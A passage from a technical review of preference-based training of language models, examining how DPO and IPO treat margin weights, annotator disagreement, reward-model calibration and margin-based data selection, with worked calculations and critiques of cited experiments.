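The model still treats evenly split pairs as even and favours the majority's choice in every other pair, but it becomes overconfident about those other pairs. For a clear majority and a large target, the best separation z is close to m + log(p/(1 − p) − 1), where m is the target and p is the majority's share, so raising the target by one point raises the separation by about one point.

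### Whole-number weights as repeated sampling

Wang and colleagues compare strength weights to repeated sampling. The comparison is exact for whole-number weights if each update uses the whole dataset. Three copies of a pair have equal losses, so their gradients add up to three times the gradient of one copy. For fractional weights, drawing pairs with probability proportional to their weight gives the same gradient on average.

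In practice, models train on small batches, and the copies usually land in different ones. By the time the model trains on the second copy, it has already learned something from the first, so the gradient factor is smaller. Take a pair at z = 0, and suppose each update moves z by the weight times the gradient factor. One update with weight 3 takes z to 1.5, while three updates with weight 1 take it to 0.5, then 0.88, then 1.17. Real steps are much smaller, which makes the difference negligible.

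If weighting a pair is like adding copies of it to the data, large weights may cause overfitting. Wang and colleagues trained their Bradley-Terry reward models for only one pass over the data because more passes caused overfitting, and a weight of 3 gives a decisive pair roughly the influence of three passes. The weighted loss still scored higher than the plain one, so repeating the decisive pairs was apparently less harmful than repeating the whole dataset.

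Multiplying every weight by the same number would have had almost no effect, because the optimiser, AdamW, adjusts its steps to the typical size of the gradients. But the weighted loss might still have won just by learning faster when training started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The plain loss did best there at the highest of the three learning rates tried, so an even higher rate might have improved it. This can't explain the weighted loss's lead when training started from the regression model, where all three losses did best at the lowest rate.

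### One label per pair

Equal weights cancel only if the optimum is finite and training reaches it. With one fixed label per pair, the best z is infinite, so training never reaches it and the weight affects how far the model has moved when training stops.

If a single pair is trained alone with very small steps, starting at an implicit margin of z = 0, the margin after training time t satisfies z + e^z = 1 + g · t, where g is the pair's weight. At t = 100, z is 4.57 with weight 1 and 5.69 with weight 3. At t = 10,000, the values are 9.21 and 10.31. The difference stays close to log 3, or 1.10, while both margins keep growing, so it shrinks relative to them.

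*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) describes a similar effect in linear classifiers that fit every training label. If the loss shrinks exponentially, as the logistic loss does at large margins, training approaches the maximum-margin classifier whatever the weights. This classifier keeps the nearest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary. If the loss shrinks more slowly, the weights have a lasting effect. For example, if the loss on our isolated pair fell like 1/z, a weight of 3 would eventually make its margin about 1.44 times as wide as a weight of 1 would.

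Language model developers usually stop long before this limit. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained DPO for two passes over the data. Early stopping also keeps a pair's weight from cancelling out when annotators disagree and both sides' votes are weighted equally. Suppose two pairs each have a 90–10 split of votes, but one has a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 3. When the first reaches z = 1.00, a predicted share of 73%, the second is at 1.72, or 85%. Both would approach 2.20 with more training, but a model stopped at this point has learned different preferences from identical votes.

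### Models that cannot fit every pair

The cancellation result also assumes that the model can set each pair's margin independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that when it can't, DPO finds the closest fit to the true preferences that the model can express, with each comparison weighted by how often it occurs. The counts don't matter if the model can express the true preferences exactly, but otherwise they determine which comparisons it gets wrong.

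Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0. B is the best response, so θ should be negative. But A usually beats C, and only a positive θ makes A more likely than C.

With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the optimum puts B above A by 0.85. If the comparison between A and C has a weight of 10, whichever of them wins, the optimum puts A above B by 0.80. The order reverses at a weight of about 3.7. The average reward then falls below that of the reference model, even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

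This example is deliberately tiny, and a large language model is far more flexible, but even a large model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. Gopalan and colleagues also propose a version of DPO with extra adjustable variables, which predicted held-out human preferences better than plain DPO in their experiments. This suggests that limited capacity matters in practice, but doesn't show how often it reverses a preference.

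### Preferences that no single score can represent

Even a fully flexible model can't fit every comparison if the preferences are inconsistent. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. No three scores can reproduce this cycle. With equal weights, DPO's loss is lowest when all three have the same score. Tripling the weight on the comparison between A and B puts A at the top, 0.46 above B, with C halfway between. Tripling the weight on the comparison between B and C instead puts B at the top.

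In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study datasets in which both responses are drawn independently from the same distribution. They prove that the best DPO model is the same for every such distribution if and only if the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Otherwise, the best model depends on the distribution, and collecting more data doesn't remove that dependence. Weighting a pair acts like adding extra copies of it to the dataset, so weights have the same kind of influence on the best model.

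This can happen even when each individual's preferences are consistent. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) considers groups of users who want different things. In one example, two responses appear equally often in the dataset, and raising the share of a third from 2% to 4% changes which of the first two DPO ranks higher. In another, DPO favours medium-length summaries that no group strongly likes.

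The scores IPO learns depend on sampling even when the Bradley-Terry model holds. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. IPO's target separations are proportional to p − ½, which is 0.231 for each neighbouring pair and 0.381 for the outer pair. Two steps of 0.231 add up to 0.462, so no scores can meet all three targets, and the sampling determines the compromise. Chen and colleagues show that under Bradley-Terry preferences, IPO still ranks the responses correctly however often each one appears, so sampling changes only the sizes of the separations.

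They also find that drawing more of the better responses tends to make the trained model more extreme. For IPO, they prove that doing so widens the separations between good responses under certain conditions. Their result for DPO is weaker and covers only small changes in sampling, but the effect is in the same direction. The effect can build up if developers repeatedly train a model on its own responses. When preferences are cyclic, the model keeps shifting between the responses indefinitely under some settings.

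### Do large margins speed up convergence?

A separate argument for decisive pairs is that they make training converge faster. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, base this claim on the curvature of the loss, which for each pair is proportional to σ(z) · σ(−z) and shrinks as the margin grows. Gradient descent is less likely to overshoot where the curvature is low.

Let γ be the share of pairs for which both the true reward difference and the model's own separation exceed a threshold. The paper gives an upper bound on the smallest gradient during training. Part of this bound is multiplied by 1 + γ · c, where c is between −1 and −0.75, so a larger γ gives a tighter bound. The proof assumes that gradients are bounded and that the model has a separate adjustable score for each response to each prompt, which means that what it learns about one response does not carry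 over to similar ones.

The theorem about selecting more of these pairs contains an error. It multiplies their sampling probability by a number μ between 0 and 1, which makes them rarer than under uniform sampling. This raises the factor to 1 + μ · γ · c and loosens the bound. With γ = 0.5, c = −0.8 and μ = 0.5, the factor rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Allowing μ to exceed 1 would fix this step.

The proof has two further problems. It treats γ as the highest share for any prompt, when the argument needs the lowest. It also bounds σ(z) · σ(−z) by 1 for the other pairs, although this product can't exceed 0.25, and so exaggerates the advantage of large margins.

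Even a corrected theorem would be of little use for identifying which pairs a model learns most from, because it counts only pairs that the model already separates widely. If the model ranks those pairs correctly, their gradients are small because there is little left to learn from them. A small gradient also doesn't guarantee better answers, nor does a tighter upper bound guarantee faster training.

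In the one-pair calculation, decisive pairs start faster but take longer to approach their optimum. Starting from z = 0, a pair with a 95–5 split moves 4.5 times as fast as one with a 60–40 split. But its optimum is about seven times as far away, and the curvature near that optimum is only a fifth as high. With equal weights and small steps, the 95–5 pair therefore takes about three times as long to cover 90% of the distance to its optimum.

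Two other theoretical papers attribute faster learning to other causes. In a simplified model, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that frequent high-quality responses strengthen the gradient and speed up learning, which fits the view that the responses matter more than the weights. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that methods trained on exact reward differences can converge faster than DPO because they avoid the randomness of preference labels. These methods teach the model to predict the size of the difference, much as Whitfill and Slocum do with payment amounts, so their advantage doesn't carry over to methods that use the difference as a weight.

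## What a small margin means

The methods so far take margins from annotators' grades, a reward model or the language model in training, and all of them have to handle small ones. A small margin can have at least four explanations, and each calls for a different treatment.

A small margin may mean that the two responses are equally good. A developer can then drop the pair, or keep it as a tie and train with a loss that pulls the two rewards together.

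The label may be unreliable, for example because an annotator misread the prompt. One response is better, but the label may be wrong about which. The pair needs another opinion or, if none is available, a low weight.

People may strongly prefer opposite answers, and then more labels won't produce a consensus. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes research that treats such disagreement as a sign of ambiguity or differing values rather than measurement error. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) lists several ways to handle it, including making smaller training updates where annotators disagree and training separate reward models for different groups, though narrow groups leave little data for each model. A developer can also set a policy, such as asking users which kind of answer they want.

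Finally, the difference may be real but subtle. If nearly every annotator preferred the tidier photosynthesis answer, the label should get full weight, even though the two rewards should stay close.

### Why an average is not enough

The table shows invented grades from four annotators on the HelpSteer2-Preference scale, which runs from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and has no zero.

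| Explanation | Grades | Average | Votes for the second response | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 of 4 | 2 |
| Strong disagreement | −3, −3, 3, 3 | 0 | 2 of 4 | 6 |
| One annotator's mistake | −3, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 3 of 4 | 4 |
| Real but subtle difference | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 4 of 4 | 0 |

Three of the four averages are zero. Indifference and strong disagreement also produce the same votes, so a reward model that predicted votes perfectly would give both pairs a probability of 50% and a score gap of zero. The range of the grades separates these two cases, but even a full set of grades can leave it unclear why an annotator disagreed. The −3 in the third row could come from someone who misread the prompt or from the only annotator who noticed a dangerous error. Written reasons, which HelpSteer2-Preference includes, would help to tell which.

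### Agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference

Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators grade each pair and measured their agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between grades of −3 and 3 counts nine times as much as one between −1 and 1. Kappa for the raw grades was 0.489, which they call moderate.

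The team's first filter dropped outlying grades and the 10% of pairs whose three closest grades still spanned more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. The second dropped the 22% of pairs with a rounded average of zero, which raised it to 0.878. Much of this improvement is automatic, because the procedure discards the grades that disagree and measures agreement among the rest.

On a scale without a zero, three grades within two points of each other can have opposite signs only if each is −1 or 1. Nearly every removed zero is therefore a 2–1 split between slight preferences. Indifferent annotators would often produce such a split, but so would annotators who noticed a subtle difference. If 80% of all annotators slightly preferred one response, three chosen at random would still split 2–1 about 48% of the time. If opinion were evenly divided, all three would agree 25% of the time.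 The filter therefore removes some pairs with a real difference and keeps some where the annotators agreed by chance. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports the same limitation in hate-speech data, where a 2–1 split could reflect a real difference of opinion or one annotator misreading the post.

Dropping outlying grades can also hide strong disagreement. If a pair has grades of −3, −3, 3, 3 and 3, dropping the two −3 grades means it enters the dataset as "much better" and gets the highest pair weight.

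### How often opinion is divided

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual annotations in two datasets. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including those removed for disagreement, and MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. They inferred HelpSteer2 preferences from annotators' separate ratings of the two responses. They counted a pair as divided if annotators chose different winners and at least one had more than a slight preference.

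By this definition, annotators were divided on 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs. In 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of all MultiPref pairs, at least one annotator considered the first response significantly better and at least one other considered the second significantly better.

The researchers also classified the causes of disagreement in samples of divided pairs, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length or level of detail played a part in 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample and 38% of the MultiPref sample. Formatting played a part in 32% and 20%, and an underspecified prompt in 22% and 20%. One underspecified prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes the server in prose and the other displays a command prompt, both reasonable readings of the request.

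Errors in the responses were a factor in only 24% and 14% of the samples, which suggests that most divided pairs reflect differences in taste or interpretation. However, the researchers inferred the causes from the pairs themselves, and a reader can find a plausible reason for almost any disagreement, even one caused by a careless click.

Later work found similar divisions in ratings of single responses. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24% of HelpSteer2 responses received both low and high helpfulness ratings. Agreement also depends on what annotators are judging. In MultiPref, they agreed fully on harmlessness for 87% of the pairs, but for 46%, some preferred one response overall and others preferred the other.

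### Detecting divided opinion

If reward models gave small score gaps to pairs that divide annotators, developers could at least find the pairs that need a closer look. Zhang and colleagues tested this using AUROC, which here is the probability that a pair with strong annotator disagreement has a smaller score gap than one without it. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The lowest score came from the 70-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues had trained with strength weights, but that model differs from the others in too many ways for us to attribute its score to the weights.

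Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label made little difference. The researchers then built models that predict a distribution for each response. One version predicts the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. As in the ordinal model, thresholds divide the differences between two responses into ties, slight preferences and significant preferences, but here the researchers set the thresholds by hand, at 0.5 and 1.5. Training matches the probability of each grade to the share of annotators who gave it. This version scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Another version, which predicts the distribution of annotators' five-point ratings, scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These scores are better than chance but too low for reliable detection.

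Winners alone can't determine the spread or a prompt's noise scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore adds coarse quality grades, such as good, normal and bad, which a language model or another reward model can supply cheaply.

*Diffusion Reward Models* does not assume that rewards are normally distributed. Its model refines random noise into a possible reward for a response, and repeating this gives a sample of rewards that can form separate clusters. This happened for 38% of responses on which annotators' helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, and for 63% of those with polarised ratings (both low and high). If these rates held across the whole dataset, about a third of the responses with clustered rewards would have polarised ratings, compared with a quarter of all responses, so clustering is a weak warning sign.

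AI judges have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues counted how often a judge model named a winner instead of a tie.

| Annotators' view of the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Divided | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly divided | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge picked a winner less often on ties, but just as often on pairs with strong disagreement as on pairs with agreement. A method that relies on the judge's preference would therefore push the language model towards one side of a real disagreement.

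### How the sources of margins compare

Human grades do carry information about reliability. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* withheld one annotator's judgement at a time on HelpSteer3 pairs where all the others agreed on the winner. When the others' average strength was at most 1.5, the withheld judgement matched theirs 96.4% of the time. Above 1.5, it always matched. In this test, "better" was as reliable as "much better", so any extra value in the strongest grade must come from the size of the win, not from confidence in the label. The test excluded pairs on which the other annotators disagreed about the winner.

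Human grades are harder to compare between prompts. About 1,000 people annotated HelpSteer2, averaging 75 examples each, so a difference in strength between two prompts may reflect only a difference between two annotators. Annotators also vary in how much they prefer length, as their frequent disputes over detail show. They may also favour the response they see last. Wang and colleagues found that the second response won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%, though stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

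The usual test of a reward model's calibration is expected calibration error. *RewardUQ* (2026) defines it as the result of grouping predictions by their probability, comparing each group's average prediction with the actual share of wins, and averaging the differences. If a model predicts 90% and is right 75% of the time, its error is 15 points. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step, because a single Bradley-Terry score is not a probability.

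Such a step can work well on benchmarks. *WildReward* (2026) uses half of a benchmark to fit a formula that turns score gaps into probabilities, and reports a calibration error of 2.76% on the other half. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* measures confidence in each response's quality tier instead of in the winner of a pair. The error on RewardBench was 26.7% for the baseline Qwen model and 5.2% for the best trained version.

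Benchmark pairs usually have a clear winner, though, and calibration may be much worse on pairs that people consider close. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators called ties, a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model gave its preferred response an average win probability of 76%, only slightly below the 84% it gave on pairs with an agreed winner. Score gaps also depend on which reward model produces them, and reward models can favour longer responses, as the smaller model in the *Nemotron-Cascade* experiments did.

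AI judges can be more sensitive than people to the order of responses. Wang and colleagues cite estimates of 25% to 75% for the position bias of GPT-4 and Claude models, compared with the 5-point difference among their own annotators. Judges also reward length, so AlpacaEval corrects for it. Their ratings also depend on the type of prompt. On ambiguous questions, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked for clarification. A gap of 1.5 points on such a prompt may reflect the judge's preference for one strategy rather than a difference in quality.

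The implicit margin is the least suitable measure of response quality, because it can grow with training even if the labels are wrong. It also sums changes over all the tokens in a response. With β = 0.1, a shift of 0.05 per token gives an implicit margin of 2 for responses of 200 tokens but only 0.5 for responses of 50. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* proves that, in a simple case, variation in response length alone can give one prompt a larger learned noise scale than another, and that dividing by length removes this effect.

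### An audit of popular datasets

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) checked the labels in five public preference datasets with FsfairX, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. In TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the rejected response scored at least as high as the chosen one in 20% to 30% of pairs. The fifth dataset, which consists of programming answers, had fewer such conflicts, probably because bugs are easier to recognise.

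FsfairX's disagreement with 20% to 30% of the labels does not mean that all of those labels are wrong. Agreement of about 75% could result from perfect labels and a scorer that is right 75% of the time, or from labels and a scorer that are each right about 85% of the time, if their errors are independent. *Diffusion Reward Models* lists FsfairX's accuracy as 63% on one benchmark of human preferences, and as 70% and 72% on two other tests of paired responses, so its errors could account for much of the disagreement. But its training data included UltraFeedback, so we expect it to agree with that dataset more than an independent scorer would.

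Some of the conflicts come from close pairs. Djuhera and colleagues note that UltraFeedback sometimes gives both responses the same AI rating, which makes the choice of winner arbitrary. In HelpSteer, most score gaps were near zero. The team also scored TuluDPO and ORPO with a Skywork reward model, which produced a similar overall pattern but more extreme gaps in both directions. A weight based on the size of the gap would therefore depend on the scorer, even where both scorers preferred the same response.

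### When a biased scorer sets the weights

A large score gap can come from a large difference in quality, a large scoring error, or both. Giving the largest gaps the most weight therefore also gives extra weight to the scorer's errors.

Suppose one response in every pair is truly better by 1 point, and length has nothing to do with quality. A scorer chooses the winner of each pair, but it adds 2 points to the longer response. In half of the pairs, both responses have the same length.

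| Type of pair | Share of pairs | Score gap | Correct winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 50% | 1 | Yes |
| Longer response is better | 25% | 3 | Yes |
| Longer response is worse | 25% | 1 | No |

Without weights, 75% of the labels are correct and the longer response wins in half of the pairs. If we weight each pair by its score gap, correct labels make up 83% of the total weight, but pairs won by the longer response make up 67%. If we keep only pairs with a gap of 3, every label is correct and the longer response always wins. Both methods increase the share of correct labels, but they also train the language model more strongly to favour longer responses.

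A stronger bias also makes the labels less accurate. With a length bonus of 5 points, the scorer gives a gap of 4 to the pairs it gets wrong and a gap of 1 to the pairs of equal length, which it gets right. Weighting by the gap then lowers the correct labels' share of the total weight from 75% to 67%. A capped weight, like CW-PO's, reduces this effect but does not remove it.

Djuhera and colleagues come close to testing this on HelpSteer3. They trained three versions each of a Llama model and a Qwen model, using all the pairs, the 40% with the largest score gaps, or the pairs where FsfairX agreed with the label. Compared with using all the pairs, keeping only the largest gaps lowered the averages on two sets of benchmarks by 0.2 and 1.5 points for Llama and by 0.3 and 0.9 points for Qwen. Keeping only the pairs where FsfairX agreed with the label raised the averages by 0.3 to 0.5 points.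 This counts against trusting large gaps, but the effects are small, and the large-gap versions also had far fewer pairs to learn from.

Agreement with the scorer was not a dependable filter either. When the team used it alone to select pairs from the five public datasets, the Llama model averaged 51.7 over 14 benchmarks, compared with 54.0 after training on unfiltered TuluDPO. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 13.8, compared with 22.7 for unfiltered TuluDPO. The paper also reports results for a large-gap filter outside HelpSteer3, but these look unreliable. The Qwen model's scores are within 0.03 points of those for unfiltered TuluDPO on all 14 benchmarks, which is very unlikely for separate training runs on different data.

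A more direct test would add a known length bias to a scorer, then train on the same pairs with and without margin weights. If the weights magnify the bias, the weighted model should write longer answers than the unweighted model, but not better ones.

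## Whether the gains are sample efficiency or a different data mix

Many papers on margins report that a model trained on a selected part of a preference dataset does as well as or better than one trained on all of it. One explanation is that the model learns more from each selected pair. Another is that selection changes the data mix, such as its topics, the length of its answers or the quality of its chosen responses. Weighting can also change the mix, without dropping any pairs.

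Sample efficiency means reaching equal performance with less data, which can mean fewer labels or fewer training pairs. Using fewer labels saves annotators' time or calls to an AI judge, while using fewer training pairs saves computation. The selection methods below reduce only the number of training pairs. The sign of a margin depends on which response won, so annotators or an AI judge must label the whole dataset before these methods can select from it.

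If a model trained on a subset beats one trained on the full dataset, sample efficiency can't be the whole explanation. Redundant pairs would waste training time, but they wouldn't make the model worse. Either the extra pairs are harmful or suit the benchmark less well, or training on the full dataset went on too long.

### Effective sample size

Weights reduce the amount of data in use even if every pair stays in the dataset. Effective sample size measures this reduction:

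n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. Suppose each pair gives an independent estimate of the same quantity, with variance s². The weighted average then has variance s² · Σw² / (Σw)². A plain average of n pairs has variance s²/n, and the two variances are equal when n = n_eff.

If 300 pairs have weight 0.9 and 700 have weight 0.1, the weights add up to 340 and their squares to 250, so the effective sample size is about 462. The 300 pairs with the higher weight supply 79% of the total weight. If the HelpSteer2-Preference pairs above "slightly better" divide evenly between the two higher grades, weights of 1, 2 and 3 give an effective sample size of 83% of the pairs, and weights of 1, 3 and 10 give 54%.

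If all pairs are equally reliable, unequal weights only make the estimate less precise. Weighting helps when the low-weight pairs are noisier. Suppose a dataset has 300 high-weight pairs and 700 low-weight pairs with nine times the variance. With equal weights, the whole dataset gives an estimate as precise as 152 reliable pairs would. Dropping the 700 noisy pairs raises this to 300. Weighting the reliable pairs at 0.9 and the noisy ones at 0.1 raises it to 378, which is a gain in sample efficiency because the labels are the same.

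The calculation assumes that every pair measures the same thing. If half of the heavy pairs are about programming, compared with a tenth of the light ones, then programming makes up 22% of the pairs but 42% of the weight. The trained model may do better on a programming benchmark because programming counted for more in training. Effective sample size does not reflect this change in the data mix, because it depends only on the weights and not on which pairs receive them.

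### What a fair comparison needs

To separate the two explanations, an experiment needs several controls:

- Equal numbers of updates. With the same number of passes over the data, a model trained on a tenth of the pairs gets only a tenth of the updates.
- A learning rate and β tuned separately for each version.
- A random subset of the same size as the selected one.
- For weights, a run that shuffles them among the pairs. This keeps the effective sample size but breaks the link between weight and margin. For a filter, shuffling produces a random subset.
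- Chosen responses of similar quality and length. Pan and colleagues achieved this for quality by changing only the rejected responses.
- Several random seeds.

Tuning can matter more than the choice of pairs. Tsai and colleagues tried two learning rates, one ten times the other, and the win rates differed by 5 to 10 points. The value of β matters too, and a lower effective β may account for part of MADPO's advantage over DPO. In *Less is More*, a Llama 3 model trained with β = 0.01 on 3,000 selected pairs did about as well as one trained on the full dataset, which was 20 times as large. But with the same β, two passes over 6,000 high-margin pairs from another dataset made Llama and Mistral models sometimes produce repeated or garbled text, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points. Lowering the learning rate by 40%, or stopping after one pass, avoided the problem.

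### Raising the minimum margin

Tsai and colleagues ran the widest test of a margin threshold, using Direct Nash Optimization. In each of three rounds, the model writes several responses to every prompt in a new batch. GPT-4o scores these responses and one of its own from 0 to 6. The method then pairs responses whose scores differ by at least a set margin and trains the model on these pairs with the DPO loss.

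| Minimum margin | Selected pairs | Average score, chosen | Average score, rejected | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

The strictest threshold left 1/82 as many pairs as the loosest, yet the win rate varied by no more than 2.4 points. The Llama model scored 31.7% before training, and training on 1,815 pairs raised its score by about 6 points.

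The sweep has no random subset of 1,815 pairs for comparison, so it doesn't show that a pair with a margin of 5 is worth 82 ordinary ones. A random subset might have done just as well, and another experiment in the paper makes this plausible. Tsai and colleagues kept the usual margin rule but varied the number of responses the model wrote per prompt from one to seven. The number of selected pairs rose from 6,733 to 68,819, while the average scores of the chosen and rejected responses barely changed. The length-controlled win rate stayed between 43.9% and 46.0%, with no trend. About a tenth of the pairs therefore did roughly as well, even without a stricter threshold to select them.

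The sweep also has several confounds. The model received fewer updates at stricter thresholds. With one pass and batches of 32, the 1,815 pairs make about 57 updates, not counting pairs replayed from earlier rounds. The 148,764 pairs would need about 4,650, or fewer if a round reached its limit of 2,000. The mix of pairs also changed. GPT-4o wrote the chosen response in about 30% of pairs at the two loosest thresholds and in 35% to 38% at the others, and the rejected responses became much worse.

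Each threshold had only one run, and the raw win rates have standard errors of up to 1.9 points. The sweep also used its own training code. At a margin of 2 it scored 37.7%, while the main ablation run with the same margin scored 43.9%, a larger difference than any within the sweep. GPT-4o rated the training pairs, wrote the answers that the model's answers were compared with, and judged the results. No run skipped the filter, so the sweep can't show whether filtering helps.

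A stricter threshold did not reduce the labelling either, because GPT-4o had to score the responses before the method could discard any pairs.

### Large margins against random subsets

*Less is More* includes random subsets. Its main experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000-pair subsets of three datasets. The external margins came from a Skywork reward model, and the implicit margins came from a model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the same dataset. The table gives win rates as judged by GPT-4.

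| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest external margins | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| External margins near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Most negative external margins | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
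| Both margins combined | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

The random subset beat the full dataset on TL;DR and, slightly, on UltraFeedback. Every run made two passes over its data, so on TL;DR the full dataset gave the model 46 times as many updates as the subset did. Some of the apparent benefit of selection may come from training for fewer updates. Comparing each selected subset with the random one avoids this problem because they are the same size.

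By that comparison, pairs with margins near zero did worse than random pairs in all six cases, and pairs with large margins did better in four. The exceptions were pairs with large external margins on HH-RLHF, where the difference was small, and pairs with large implicit margins on TL;DR, where it was nearly 16 points.

The method that combines the two margins, BeeS, avoided both failures. It first converts each margin into a probability that the label is correct, using a straight line between a lower and an upper limit. It then combines the probabilities p₁ and p₂ as

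p₁p₂ / ( p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) )

Combining two probabilities of 0.9 gives 0.99, but combining 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.5. A pair therefore ranks near the top only if neither source gives it a low probability.

A second experiment used 6,000 pairs, about a tenth of the data, to train 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. Across four combinations of model and dataset, training on pairs chosen by BeeS gave a length-controlled win rate 4.9 to 10.1 points higher than training on a random subset, and 1.4 to 4.1 points higher than training on the full dataset. The random subsets all did worse than the full datasets, so the BeeS advantage can't come just from training for less time.

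This is good evidence that these margins carry useful information, but it does not show whether that information is about label reliability or answer quality. Pairs with large external margins tend to have higher-quality chosen responses, and *Less is More* did not match its subsets on that quality. Fine-tuning on the selected chosen responses alone would show how much of the gain depends on comparing them with rejected ones.

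### Dropping the pairs a model finds hardest

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some pairs are too difficult for a given model. To measure difficulty, they split the dataset in half, train a model with DPO on each half, and compute its loss on each pair in the other half. They repeat this with three random splits and average each pair's losses. The hardest pairs are therefore those with the most negative implicit margins when held out of training. Their method, Selective DPO, drops the hardest half of UltraFeedback and trains on the rest, from easiest to hardest.

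Selective DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.1% on Mistral 7B, compared with 15.1% for plain DPO, and 24.9% on Llama 3 8B, compared with 18.2%. But Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for their own method and took the DPO results from the SimPO paper. They also acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favour longer responses.

Their better evidence comes from runs with three seeds, in which they tuned the learning rate for plain DPO and reused it for the other versions. According to a reward model, all four models did better when trained on the easier pairs than on the full data, on both datasets. Shuffling the easier pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the gain came from leaving out the hard pairs and not from the order.

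Gao and colleagues also tested other explanations on one model. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not prevent the drop in performance, and neither did changing the learning rate or mixing random pairs into each batch. They conclude that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. In support of this, the share of pairs that gave the best result rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

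Two points complicate this explanation. First, the flipping test does not rule out label noise. If the hardest 40% of pairs include both correct and incorrect labels, flipping all of them would create new errors while fixing old ones. Second, *Less is More* reports that training loss fell as fast on the pairs with the most negative margins as on those with the most positive ones. The model could learn the negative-margin pairs when it trained on them alone, so they may be hard mainly because they conflict with the rest of the data.

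Selective DPO also provides the clearest sign of a changed data mix. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Mistral scored 40.7 before preference training, 30.4 after DPO and only 14.5 after Selective DPO. When Gao and colleagues kept 60% of the pairs instead of 50%, the score was 28.6. They say the score fell because mathematics problems are common among the hard pairs, and because the trained model often gave correct answers in a conversational style that the test does not accept. The other three models also scored 0.8 to 6.1 points lower on GSM8K with Selective DPO than with DPO, and AlpacaEval alone would not have revealed these losses.

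The method doesn't save computation either. Before the final training begins, it trains six models on half the data each, which takes as much computation as three passes over the full dataset.

### Keeping the pairs with the smallest implicit margins

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They compute implicit margins with an existing preference-trained Llama 3 model, then keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. They argue that pairs with margins near zero have larger gradients than pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

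The argument assumes that margins are positive, but the method ranks pairs by signed value, so a margin of −5 comes before a margin of 0. It therefore selects the pairs for which the Llama 3 model scores the rejected response furthest above the chosen one.

The table gives length-controlled win rates for Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which scored 2.6% before DPO.

| Dataset | Smallest 10% | Random 10% | Full dataset |
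|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

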